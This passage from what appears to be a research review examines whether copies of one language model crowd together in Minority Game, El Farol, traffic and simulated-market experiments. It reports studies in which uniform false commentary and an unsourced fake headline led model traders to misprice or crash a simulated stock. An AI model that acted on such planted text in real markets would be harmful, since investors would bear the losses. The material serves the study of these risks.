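The results fit herding much better than sharing. A single frontier agent did slightly better than its competitors but still lost more often than it won. Two or three frontier agents had no advantage, and six did much worse than the five secondary agents they played against.

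Eleven coin-flippers would average −0.25 points each, or about 4.1 winners per round. The all-secondary population did about as well, while the all-frontier population had about 3.3 winners per round. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so sharing a model isn't enough to cause crowding. The copies also have to respond to the history strongly enough to move together. The average correlation between agents' choices was 0.00 in the all-secondary games and 0.16 in the all-frontier games. Between frontier agents in the mixed games, it was 0.22 to 0.25.

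The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each setting was run only one to three times. For example, the two runs with six frontier agents gave advantages of −0.25 and −0.41. The measured threshold of 0.13 is close to the prediction, whose 95% range is 0.07 to 0.25. The secondary agents' lean is also hard to distinguish from no lean, because the same method would give agents that chose by coin flip an average ε of 0.022.

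### A shared rule that ignores the crowd

When six of the eleven agents are frontier agents, they are a majority whichever side they favor, so they would lose even if they weren't trying to outguess the secondary agents. Chong and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of their model in which the frontier agents share a rule that opposes the crowd after half of the histories and agrees with it after the other half. This version predicts an advantage of −0.28 for six frontier agents, which is almost the same as herding predicts, and the same correlation between them as herding does.

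The two explanations' predictions differ most for a single frontier agent. Herding predicts an advantage of +0.10, and the rule that ignores the crowd predicts +0.01. The measured advantage of +0.11 favors herding, but its standard error of 0.13 is too large to distinguish the two. Frontier agents opposed the crowd's lean 54% of the time, about midway between the 50% expected from ignoring the crowd and the 60% expected from herding.

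The difference matters to a firm that hopes to profit from being the first to use a better model, but it matters much less for crowding, since both versions predict that a large group of copies will lose. Adding a private random number to each prompt lowered the frontier agents' correlation in some games but didn't restore their advantage.

### Fifty drivers on two roads

Larger groups of copies have done far worse in a traffic version of the game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip takes 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own road choices and trip times from the last five rounds. Some groups also received a traffic message each round.

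Average travel time converts exactly to the coin-toss scale. If the average is T minutes, the average squared net vote divided by the number of agents, N, is N(T − 60)/40. With 50 agents, this is 1 if the agents flip coins and 50 if they all always take the same road.

| Daily message | Average trip | Waste (chance = 1) | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 45 | Nearly everyone changes road every day |
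| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | 14 | Smaller swings |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes | 5 | Fairly close to an even split |
| The same, plus a warning that others may switch to it | 95 minutes | 44 | Nearly everyone stays on one crowded road |

Without a message, private records didn't keep the copies from crowding onto the same road. In one run, 29 copies took one road and had a slow trip, while 21 took the other and had a fast one, so both groups learned which road was faster. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, making the next split 48 to 2.

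The warning caused a different failure. Agents avoided the emptier road because they expected others to move there, but hardly any did. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. All ten groups stayed on one road, even when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds.

The size of the effect depended on the model and on how much it reasoned. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged 92 minutes when it didn't reason, but only 70 to 75 minutes with low or medium reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged about 90 minutes at its default reasoning level with or without the warning. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often, but it added only about three to five minutes to their trips. Every prompt told agents to consider how other drivers might react, which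 could have encouraged them to second-guess the emptier road.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 240 people in groups of 20. The groups averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's travel times or the warning, the same as if they had chosen by flipping coins. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning. The two experiments took place at different times, and only the people could earn a bonus for shorter trips.

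Some people usually took the road the message recommended and others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through the game. This resembles the crowds and anticrowds in Hart and Johnson's theory, whose opposing choices cancel out. The GPT agents lacked this variety. With the warning, 98 out of 100 took the recommended road less than 10% of the time.

When people and GPT agents shared the roads, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Another 240 people, who all saw the warning, played in mixed groups of 20. They knew that some players were AI but not how many.

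| GPT agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

Five agents did little harm because the 15 people could balance them. Fifteen agents on one road are a majority whatever the people do, so the agents' similarity hurt their own results. Chong and colleagues' frontier agents likewise did worst relative to the other players when they outnumbered those players.

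### Overload is not the same as crowding

Two other studies used the El Farol version of the game, where the capacity needn't be half the population, and measured how often attendance exceeded capacity. Attendance can be too high because agents move together or because each agent goes too often, so a high overload rate isn't necessarily a sign of crowding.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 games with three or four agents each. The agents knew the capacity and saw recent attendance. With four agents and room for two, agents deciding by coin flip would exceed capacity in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku exceeded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5%.

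Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models find the same patterns and act on them together. But four agents acting independently would also produce these rates if each went 64% or 74% of the time. In games with three agents and room for one, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Overload still ranged from 25% when the prompts described every agent as cautious to 89% when they described every agent as optimistic.

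The comparison between larger and smaller models is also confounded, because Mori and Johnson changed the number of agents, the capacity, the personalities and the method of randomizing between runs along with the model size. They also give no confidence intervals for the two overload rates. They acknowledge that isolating the effect of model size would require varying these factors separately.

A second experiment seems to contradict the idea that diversity protects a population. In Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson, who also co-wrote the crowd–anticrowd theory, compared five kinds of population:

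1. Identical agents that don't learn.
2. Identical agents that learn.
3. Agents on different models that don't learn.
4. Agents on different models that learn.
5. Agents on different models that learn and form groups with similar agents.

In the main experiment, seven agents ran on six very small language models, including GPT-2. The agents saw recent attendance figures, and a program used each model's forecast of the next figure to set the agent's probability of going. Some agents could also learn, by adjusting how far they followed or opposed the forecast. Identical agents that didn't learn had the lowest overload when capacity was below about half the population, while the two kinds of diverse, learning agents did best when it was above half.

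However, Johnson's identical agents in the first population decided by flipping independent coins, not by using a language model. The coins were weighted so that average attendance equals capacity. By "identical" he means that the agents have the same odds, whereas copies of a model are a worry because they may make the same choices. His advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use identical cheap software therefore holds only if each car randomizes independently and goes to charge about two sevenths of the time.

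When resources were scarce, Johnson's diverse learners even did better than his identical learners, which had the highest overload of all five populations. Johnson calculated the results for both identical populations mathematically, so he never tested copies of a language model against a mixture of models.

The reversal at half capacity also doesn't require tribes or learning. The table shows how often seven independent agents would exceed capacity with the weighted coin and with a fair one.

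| Capacity | Coin weighted to match capacity | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The weighted coin does better up to a capacity of 3, and the fair coin does better from 4 onward. Johnson's agents that formed groups resemble the fair coin-flippers. They exceeded a capacity of 1 in 91.5% of rounds, and their average attendance stayed around 3 to 4 even when there was room for more. Much of the difference between his populations may therefore come from how well average attendance matched capacity. This doesn't explain why forming groups reduced overload under scarcity and increased it when capacity was ample.

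### Agents that talk or watch one another

Copies of a model can develop different roles when they have time and can talk. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents moved one square at a time, exchanged messages with those nearby and kept short written memories. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside could tell.

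In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the comfortable level. Some agents stayed outside until the end, and in one run an agent repeatedly left to make room for others. But the prompt gave the agents no goal and offered no reward for avoiding the crowd. The agents also couldn't all switch at once, since walking to the bar took many steps. So the relatively steady attendance doesn't show that copies would coordinate in the Minority Game. Takata and colleagues found that agents gathered before entering a bar but not before entering a library, which suggests the agents drew on social habits learned in training.

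Showing agents more of one another's past choices tends to make congestion worse. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six different games for 20 rounds each. In El Farol, the group's payoff tended to fall when each agent could observe more of the others. Agents tended to avoid the choices they had just seen others make. If many agents see the same past choices and react this way, they all move to the same alternative.

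### Do these results fit the predicted transition?

Taken at face value, Chong and colleagues' result contradicts the standard theory. With three rounds of history and eleven agents, α is 8/11, or about 0.73, which is well above the efficiency transition at 0.3374 and in the region where Moro reports less waste than chance. Galla and Sherrington's formula gives ratios of 0.22 and 0.35 for values of α on either side of this one, but the all-frontier population had a ratio of 2.59. The small population doesn't explain the difference, since Savit and colleagues' simulations with 11 to 1,001 agents fell on nearly the same curve.

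However, α may not have a definite value for agents like these. *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* (2026) defines it as the size of the "information space", meaning the number of situations the agents' strategies distinguish, divided by the number of agents. Yeung and Zhang note that the usual curve also holds when the signals come from outside the game. So the theory can apply without a literal memory of past winners, but only if the number of signals is known.

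A language model's prompt doesn't determine how many situations the model distinguishes. Chong and colleagues' game had eight possible public histories, but each agent also saw its own last three choices, which makes 64 combinations even before counting total scores. With 64 situations, α is 5.8. If the model responds only to which side won last, there are two situations and α is 0.18, on the other side of the transition.

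The transition also depends on how many strategies each agent has. Challet and colleagues calculated that giving each agent three strategies instead of two would raise the critical α to about 0.84, which would put the eleven-agent game in the crowded phase. A language model doesn't have a countable set of strategies to compare with either number.

Like the blocs described earlier, copies of a model add votes without adding much variety, so dividing by the number of agents no longer measures how well the population can balance itself.

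These failures are also more predictable than those in the crowded phase, where the last m winners don't help anyone predict the next one. In the traffic game without messages, the winning road alternated almost every day, so a driver could usually win by taking the road that had been crowded the day before. With the warning, the same road won nearly every time, and people in the mixed groups learned to use it. Chong and colleagues' herding model likewise assumes that agents have a fixed bias toward one option after each history, which an outsider could exploit.

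Choosing yesterday's less crowded road lost almost every day. In the standard game, that strategy's score would fall and agents would switch to another, but the GPT agents kept following it for 60 rounds. Their failure looks more like a shared response that they failed to unlearn than like the crowded phase, where learning causes the surges.

Ezaki and colleagues' comparison with simple simulated learners supports the same conclusion. Without a message, these learners split about as evenly as coin-flippers. When they saw both roads' travel times, they began to switch roads together, with an average split of about 94–6, as one would expect from the Minority Game when everyone learns from the same public record. The same information had the opposite effect on the GPT agents, making their average split more even, from about 98–2 to 73–27.

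The amount of waste is also hard to explain with independently drawn strategies. With 50 agents and a very short memory, the two-step cycle described earlier would give a ratio of about 7, because half the agents can't change sides after a given history. The GPT agents reached 45 because almost all of them could change sides and did so together.

### Has anyone varied both memory and population size?

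None of these experiments varied memory and population size independently. Manuca et al. and Savit et al. used that method to show that waste in the standard game depends on α.

| Study | Agents per game | Record of past rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | 11 | 3 rounds |
| Ezaki and colleagues | 20 or 50 | 5 days, with other lengths in some groups of 20 |
| Johnson | 7, 11 or 15 | 10 rounds |
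| Mori and Johnson | 3 or 4 | 5 to 10 rounds, changed along with other settings |
| Takata and colleagues | 20 | A short memory written by each agent |
| Ilami and Heydari | 10 | The last result, plus the past choices of the agents observed |

Changing the number of agents alone can't settle the question. Yeung and Zhang note that the variance of the net vote grows with N² below the transition and with N above it. Ezaki and colleagues' warned agents fit the N² pattern, since groups of 20 and 50 both averaged about 95 minutes and so were about equally lopsided. But the variance would also grow roughly with N² if the agents were copies whose actions had a fixed correlation.

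Varying memory as well would help separate the two explanations. In the crowded phase, a longer memory reduces waste because agents respond to more distinct histories. If copies share a rule that uses only the last result, a longer memory should make no difference. Ezaki and colleagues found that warned agents still ended up on one road when given their full personal history. This fits a shared rule, but they didn't test full histories without the warning or in groups of any size other than 20.

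*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could make a full test affordable. The researchers asked models to describe a strategy and then write it as a computer program, so they could run groups of up to 256 agents without calling the model every round. They also compared how the programs responded to every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short game. Their games were about cooperation, but the same method in the Minority Game would show how many histories a model's strategies distinguish and how alike the strategies are. The programs can react to past rounds, but the model can't rewrite them during the game, so the test would miss any copies of the model that change their strategy after a run of losses.

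## Do financial markets reward being in the minority?

Financial markets reward being in the minority when price moves reverse, and being in the majority when they continue. The Minority Game therefore describes traders who rush into the same opportunity and spoil it, but not a price that stays wrong for months or a fall in prices that sets off more selling.

### One trade in two rounds

The argument for comparing markets to the minority game is that heavy buying raises the price, so traders who buy with the crowd pay more. Chakraborti and colleagues add that, as in the game, traders lose on average because of trading costs, and they tend to remove predictable patterns by exploiting them.

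The case against is that a purchase earns nothing until the trader sells, so buying just ahead of a crowd pays.

A trade that lasts two rounds contains both effects. Let A₁ and A₂ be the net demand in each round, meaning the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. Suppose that net demand of A changes the price by A/λ dollars, where λ is the number of extra buyers it takes to raise the price by a dollar, and that everyone trades at the new price. A trader opens a position in round 1 and closes it in round 2. Let a be +1 for a trader who buys first, and −1 for one who first sells borrowed shares and later buys them back. The profit per share is

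a × (price in round 2 − price in round 1) = a × A₂/λ.

The first round's demand, A₁, cancels out because buying with a crowd raises both the purchase price and the later sale price. The buyer loses money only if the price then falls.

Take 101 traders, a starting price of 100 dollars and λ = 10. In round 1, 61 traders buy and 40 sell, so net demand is 21 and the price rises to 102.10. The result depends on what happens next:

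| Round 2 | Net demand | Price | Profit for round 1 buyers | Profit for round 1 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone closes their position | −21 | 100.00 | −2.10 | +2.10 |
| Newcomers buy more than the others sell | +15 | 103.60 | +1.50 | −1.50 |

If everyone closes at once, the 61 buyers have to sell and the 40 sellers have to buy, so net demand reverses exactly and the minority wins. If newcomers keep buying, the majority wins. More generally, suppose that A₂ is on average −φ times A₁. The expected profit is then

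−φ × a × A₁/λ.

When φ is positive, price moves tend to reverse, so traders gain by being in the minority, as in the Minority Game. When φ is negative, price moves tend to continue, and traders gain by siding with the majority.

### Expectations can decide which game traders play

Traders must act before they know A₂, so they rely on a forecast of it. Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, showed that the same market can produce either a minority game or a majority game, depending on that forecast.

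*Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* bases its argument on a simple forecasting rule. Contrarians expect part of the latest price move to reverse. If the price has just risen from 100 to 102.10 and they expect half of the rise to disappear, they forecast 101.05 and wish they had sold. Trend followers expect the rise to continue, perhaps to 103.15, and wish they had bought. Contrarians therefore judge their strategies by the minority payoff, and trend followers judge theirs by the majority payoff.

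Marsili also found that both expectations are self-fulfilling. Traders who expect reversals trade in a way that produces reversals, and traders who expect trends trade in a way that produces trends. Whether a market resembles a minority game or a majority game therefore depends partly on what its traders expect.

According to *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, traders who all relied on the same price history should form the same expectations and so all play the same game, either minority or majority. Real markets keep both kinds of trader because people revise their forecasts as prices change. Copies of a base model might vary less. If training led the model to extrapolate trends, its copies could push a market towards the majority game, where traders profit by agreeing and the copies have no reason to learn to differ.

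Physicists have also built models with both majority and minority players, such as the one in *Statistical mechanics of the mixed majority-minority game with random external information*. In *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model*, minority behaviour emerges although no rule rewards it. Agents try to anticipate the next round's majority, and this aim alone leads to trivial results. Once agents disagree about the right price and can decline to trade, they behave much like Minority Game players over a range of settings. Their disagreement also makes the price less volatile.

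### The $-game

Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, called the minority payoff a "fundamental misconception" of how markets work. Their agents hold strategy tables as usual, but score each choice by the net demand in the following round:

payoff = a(t) × A(t + 1).

This is the two-round profit derived above, apart from the factor λ. A good strategy sometimes joins the minority to sell at a peak and sometimes joins the majority to profit from a continuing rise.

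Andersen and Sornette ran an ordinary Minority Game with 501 agents and tracked how much money the agents would have made at the resulting prices. The agent with the best minority score consistently lost money, while the agent with the worst score did relatively well.

They then let agents play the $-game with no limit on how much they could buy or sell. The price always rose towards infinity or fell to zero within tens or hundreds of rounds. The researchers attribute this to a "stubborn majority" of agents. When these agents buy, the price rises, which improves the scores of strategies that recommend buying, so the agents buy again. They all gain at the expense of the market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of every trade. Acting alike is therefore an advantage in the $-game, unlike in the Minority Game.

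The advantage mostly disappeared when each agent could hold only one position at a time. An agent that has already bought can't add to demand, which stops the feedback. Prices then looked realistic, and the outcome depended on memory. Among 101 agents with five strategies each, those that remembered one round always beat the market maker, and those that remembered 11 rounds always lost to it.

In *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, Ferreira and Marsili noted that when an agent in the $-game buys, it scores the trade by what it would earn from selling one round later, but it doesn't have to sell. In their simulations, such agents behaved like majority players. When agents had to reverse each trade one round later, the $-game behaved much like the Minority Game, even if half the agents opened their trades in even rounds and the other half in odd rounds.

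That result depends heavily on the set-up, in which every purchase forces a sale in the next round and pushes the price back. Traders who can hold shares for months don't create such quick reversals. Ferreira and Marsili also mixed $-game players with equal numbers of either minority or majority players, who largely determined the outcome. With minority players, volatility kept falling as α decreased to about 0.1, well into what is normally the crowded phase, whereas with majority players it rose.

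In *Inter-pattern speculation*, Challet clarifies the dispute by following a single trade order by order. Suppose a trader sees a price of 100 and decides to buy, but other buyers get in first and the trader pays 101. Later the quoted price is 106 and the trader decides to sell, but other sellers get in first and the trader receives 104. The profit of 3 is the gain of 6 between the two quotes, minus 1 lost when buying and 2 lost when selling. The trader wants to be in the minority when entering and leaving the market, and wants the majority to move the price in the trader's favor in between.

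The longer the trader holds the shares, the less the entry and exit matter. Challet concludes that people who trade constantly, such as market makers, come closest to playing a minority game. By this reasoning, the game should be a better model of AI agents that trade every few seconds than of agents that manage a pension fund.

### Producers, speculators and the option to stay out

Players of the basic game lose on average, which raises the question of why speculators would take part. *Minority Games and stylized facts* argues that they profit from producers, the traders who use the market for business and follow a fixed strategy. For example, a manufacturer that converts its foreign earnings on a regular schedule may create a pattern that speculators can exploit. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues (2001) describe the relationship as symbiosis, because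 speculators weaken the patterns they exploit, which reduces the producers' losses.

The basic game also makes everyone trade in every round, whereas real traders can sit out, as Hart and Johnson note. Challet and Marsili added this option in *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model*. Each speculator has one random strategy and keeps a running score for it. Each round, the score changes by the minority payoff minus a small amount ε, which stands for whatever makes a speculator reluctant to trade, such as costs. The speculator normally trades only while the score is positive. Producers trade regardless. A random public signal with P possible values replaces the 2^m histories.

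As more speculators join, their trading removes the patterns that producers create. With one producer per signal value, the market becomes almost unpredictable at about 4.15 speculators per value. Beyond that point, the market has a transition at ε = 0. Most speculators stay out if ε is slightly positive, while the number trading keeps growing with the number available if ε is slightly negative.

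Close to this transition, simulated prices resemble real ones in two ways. Price changes have fat tails, so extreme moves are far more common than under a bell curve, and volatility is clustered, so large moves tend to follow other large moves. In a bell curve, moves of more than four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than moves of more than two. In real markets, doubling the size of a large move makes it only about eight times rarer. In the simulation with 20 speculators per signal value and ε = 0.01, it made it about seven times rarer.

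Both features arise because speculators end up reacting to their own trades. Their scores mostly reflect the producers' pattern while it is strong. Once the speculators have removed nearly all of that pattern, their scores mostly reflect random swings caused by their own trading, and many of them enter or leave the market together.

A Minority Game market crashes when speculators far outnumber producers. In *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang simulated a market with 9,600 speculators and 320 producers. After a crash, all the speculators stayed out, which left the producers' patterns unexploited. The speculators gradually returned, and their numbers fluctuated more and more until a large group rushed in at once and the price jumped. The jump was equally likely to be up or down.

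Challet and colleagues argue that real markets operate near such a transition, because profitable patterns attract speculators until the patterns are barely detectable. The statistical resemblance between the model and real markets is weak evidence for this. Andersen and Sornette object that many models, including irrelevant ones, reproduce the same statistics, as does their own $-game. The same statistical features also vanished in the crash model when speculators accounted for their own effect on the price.

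Challet and Marsili found that fat tails and clustering also disappear abruptly as the market grows, if the numbers of speculators, producers and signal values all increase in proportion. The range of conditions that produces them shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of agents, so halving the range takes 16 times as many agents. Adding exact copies of existing agents wouldn't have this effect, because it makes the blocs larger without creating new ones.

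### Three ways a shared model could fail

Copies that place the same orders move prices more under either payoff, but the payoff determines whether they lose money by acting alike, and so whether they have a reason to stop. A shared model could waste opportunities through crowding, keep a price wrong for a long time, or set off a self-reinforcing sell-off, and the payoff isn't the same in all three cases.

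Suppose a share worth 102 dollars trades at 100, and many copies of a model notice at once. A few buyers could close the gap and make a profit. But the copies drive the price to 105, buy at that price, and lose 3 dollars a share when it returns to 102. The Minority Game describes this failure well. Challet suggests that the game's two sides should represent using an opportunity and leaving it alone, rather than buying and selling. Traders then compete for predictability, which runs out if too many use it. Losses give the copies a reason to hold back, but if they all do so at once, the next opportunity goes unused.

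Now suppose the copies all value a share at 120 dollars when it is worth 100. They buy until the price is near 120, and it stays there as long as they keep their opinion. They haven't lost any money yet, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. The Minority Game can't represent this, because a strategy that keeps siding with the majority keeps losing points. Challet notes that bubbles don't exist in the game.

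His own model, in which agents hold shares between one signal and another, comes closer. With 1,000 agents and no minimum profit required to trade, the price rose or fell until everyone held the same position. It then stayed there because every agent expected the move to continue and none wanted to close its position. When agents required a small minimum profit, some eventually withdrew and the price returned to its starting level. The model has no outsiders who know what the share is worth, so it can't show how long a mispricing would last if they traded.

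In a self-reinforcing sell-off, a falling price leads copies to sell, and their selling lowers the price further. Selling early is profitable because others sell afterwards. In the two-round formula, φ is then negative, which gives the majority payoff. The $-game's collapse to zero is an extreme case. In the Minority Game, by contrast, strategies that sell with the crowd lose points, so the same history is less likely to start another wave of selling when it recurs. The crashes in the version with producers also differ from this kind of sell-off, because speculators cause them by rushing into the market. None of these games includes loans that force traders to sell when prices fall. Such forced selling can keep a sell-off going even when the traders would prefer to wait.

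A sell-off resembles the Minority Game in that not everyone can get out early. Challet describes markets as escape games, in which traders try to enter and leave before the majority does. Copies of a model that react to the same signal at the same moment can't leave before one another. If they all sell in the same round, they get the same low price, and selling beats waiting only if other traders sell after them.

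## What happens in simulated markets with language-model traders?

Language-model traders can keep a simulated price close to an asset's true value or drive it far away, and they act alike in both cases. In one set of experiments, they made prices more accurate than random traders did, as long as they saw a good estimate of the value. When they all read the same false commentary, the price error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

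### Useful and harmful agreement

If a share worth $120 trades at $100, traders who all buy it move the price towards its value. A high correlation between traders can therefore be useful. To separate this kind of agreement from the rest, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's action into two parts:

action = λ × (value − price) + residual.

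The first part is corrective, because it pushes the price towards the value. λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the trader's actions at many price gaps. With λ = 1.5 and a gap of $20, the corrective part is a purchase of 30 shares. If the trader buys 36, the residual is 6. The residual can reflect chance, a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash, and it isn't necessarily a mistake.

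Independent residuals cancel out in a large population, but correlated ones don't. If σ² is the variance of one trader's residual and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' residuals, the variance of the average residual is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

This is the formula for correlated votes, applied to an average instead of a total. Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor. In their measurements, a single model had a residual variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. Ten traders would bring the variance down to about 0.011, and a million more would only lower it to about 0.010.

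### More capable models agree more

Those figures come from a test in which seven models responded to the same 64 market scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between value and price, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model for each scenario, removed the corrective part and compared the residuals for all 21 pairs of models.

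The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely their residuals matched. This held whether general capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a public ranking of chatbots, neither of which measures trading skill. Together with a control for whether the models shared a provider, the test explained 58% of the variation between pairs and the ranking explained 48%. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

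The provider result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same company share more errors, but it rests on only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven includes only three such pairs. The evidence on capability is also weaker than 21 independent observations would be, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs.

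A higher correlation doesn't by itself mean more risk, because the floor is ρσ² and a more capable model might have smaller residuals. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but they report one floor for the whole panel, so we can't tell whether the floor rises with capability. The residuals also include sensible reactions to trends and analysts, which better models might well share.

The panel compared different models, and copies of one model would probably have more in common. But averaging five answers removes much of the random variation that would separate individual traders, so the measured correlation may be too high for traders who each act on a single answer.

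### The same traders with true and false information

Ross and colleagues then had models trade a single asset in a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The traders saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the value. In each market, some traders were copies of one model and the rest placed random orders.

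The average distance between price and value fell steadily as copies replaced random traders. The models that reacted most strongly to a gap kept prices closest to value. In markets made up entirely of copies, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a λ of about 1.51 and an average error of $1.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a λ of 1.15 and an error of $2.10. Random traders are an easy standard to beat, though, because they have no information about the value.

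In another experiment, every trader also read eight pieces of commentary in each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions. The models still beat the random traders, and every order the models placed moved the price towards the value. In the other version, all eight pieces said that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. A trader who saw an estimate of $120 and believed the commentary would value the share at about $92 to $96.

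The price error now rose with the share of model traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable of the three models on general tests, but in markets with no random traders, only 42% of its orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini.

This experiment shows a worst case in which nobody disagrees. Every source gave the false message in every round, the message included an instruction to act on it, and no informed trader was there to profit from the mispricing. Each condition had only three runs. The result was a lasting mispricing rather than the crowding that the Minority Game describes.

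### Models that ignore the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found less herding among language models than among people. They repeated, with language models, an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100 while the others watch. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Traders herd when they trade with the crowd regardless of their hint.

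Whether herding is profitable depends on how quickly the price adjusts to trades. Suppose the first two traders buy and the third gets a bad hint. The two purchases suggest two good hints, and the bad hint cancels one of them, leaving a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. It is therefore worth 70 on average. If the price has fully adjusted to the two purchases, it is about 84.5, and the third trader should sell. If the price is still 50, the trader should ignore the hint and buy.

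The four models relied on their hints much more than the professionals did:

| Price response to trades | Traders | Followed the hint | Made the same trade whatever the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Professionals | 46% | 19% |
| Full | Models | 61% | 9% |
| Slow | Professionals | 51% | 12% |
| Slow | Models | 97% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, the models did not trade on at least one of the two possible hints. When they ignored the hint and traded, they always went against the crowd.

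The models' reasoning suggests that they avoided herding by ignoring other traders' information. In about 63% of their explanations, they valued the asset at 70 after a good hint or 30 after a bad one, without considering earlier trades. This cost them money when the price moved slowly, because herding would have paid in about 37% of their decisions.

Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance meant to maximize profit. With slow prices, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. But the prompt stated when following the crowd was the best choice, so the result shows that models often take such advice. They might not start herding if a firm simply asked them to make money. Amazon's Nova Pro never herded with slow prices, even with the advice.

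Copies can show little herding in this sense and still make correlated trades. Two copies that always follow their hints make the same trade 58% of the time, because that is how often two independent hints match (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). If they received the same hint, they would make the same trade every time. The private hints in the experiment add variety to the trades, and competing firms that feed a model the same news might lack that variety.

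Copies of a model can fail together without following one another, as happened when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the change well. Hansen and Lee say their study is about herding and leaves the risks of many firms using the same model to other research.

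Models may also give more weight to opinions than to other people's trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contrasts Hansen and Lee's results with an experiment in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

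The number of models in a market doesn't show how varied its orders will be, because the wording of news can determine how alike the traders turn out to be. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran markets with five agents from each of three small models. When they added an explanation to a factual announcement of layoffs, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the market switched from selling to buying. After an announcement that a company was issuing shares to raise money, all-Mistral markets produced only buy orders and all-Qwen markets produced only sell orders.

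### How many sellers it takes to cause a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports simulations in which a few hundred agents were enough to crash a thinly traded stock. Wang and Saxena first asked three models what to do with a holding of 300 shares. After an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they almost always sold the whole holding.

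Wang and Saxena then used the probabilities they had measured to simulate an hour of trading by agents. Each agent made one decision every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. The share was worth $100 throughout, and a price fall of at least 5% counted as a crash. With DeepSeek's probabilities, the fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed. The other two models gave similar results.

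The speed of selling affects the price more than the number of shares sold. The market includes traders who know the true value and together buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below it. If an outside seller disposes of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, these traders can absorb the sales at a price about $2.50 below the value. If there are 400 agents and 14 out of 15 see the headline, they sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second, and the price must fall about $5.80 below the value to attract enough buying. The average fall in the simulation was larger, at 9.6%, partly because each sale moves the price more when the market is volatile.

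Some differences between the agents raised the number needed for a crash, but others hardly helped. These are the results with the fake headline:

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crash with 200 agents | Runs that crash with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None (a repeat of the main setting) | 93% | 100% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
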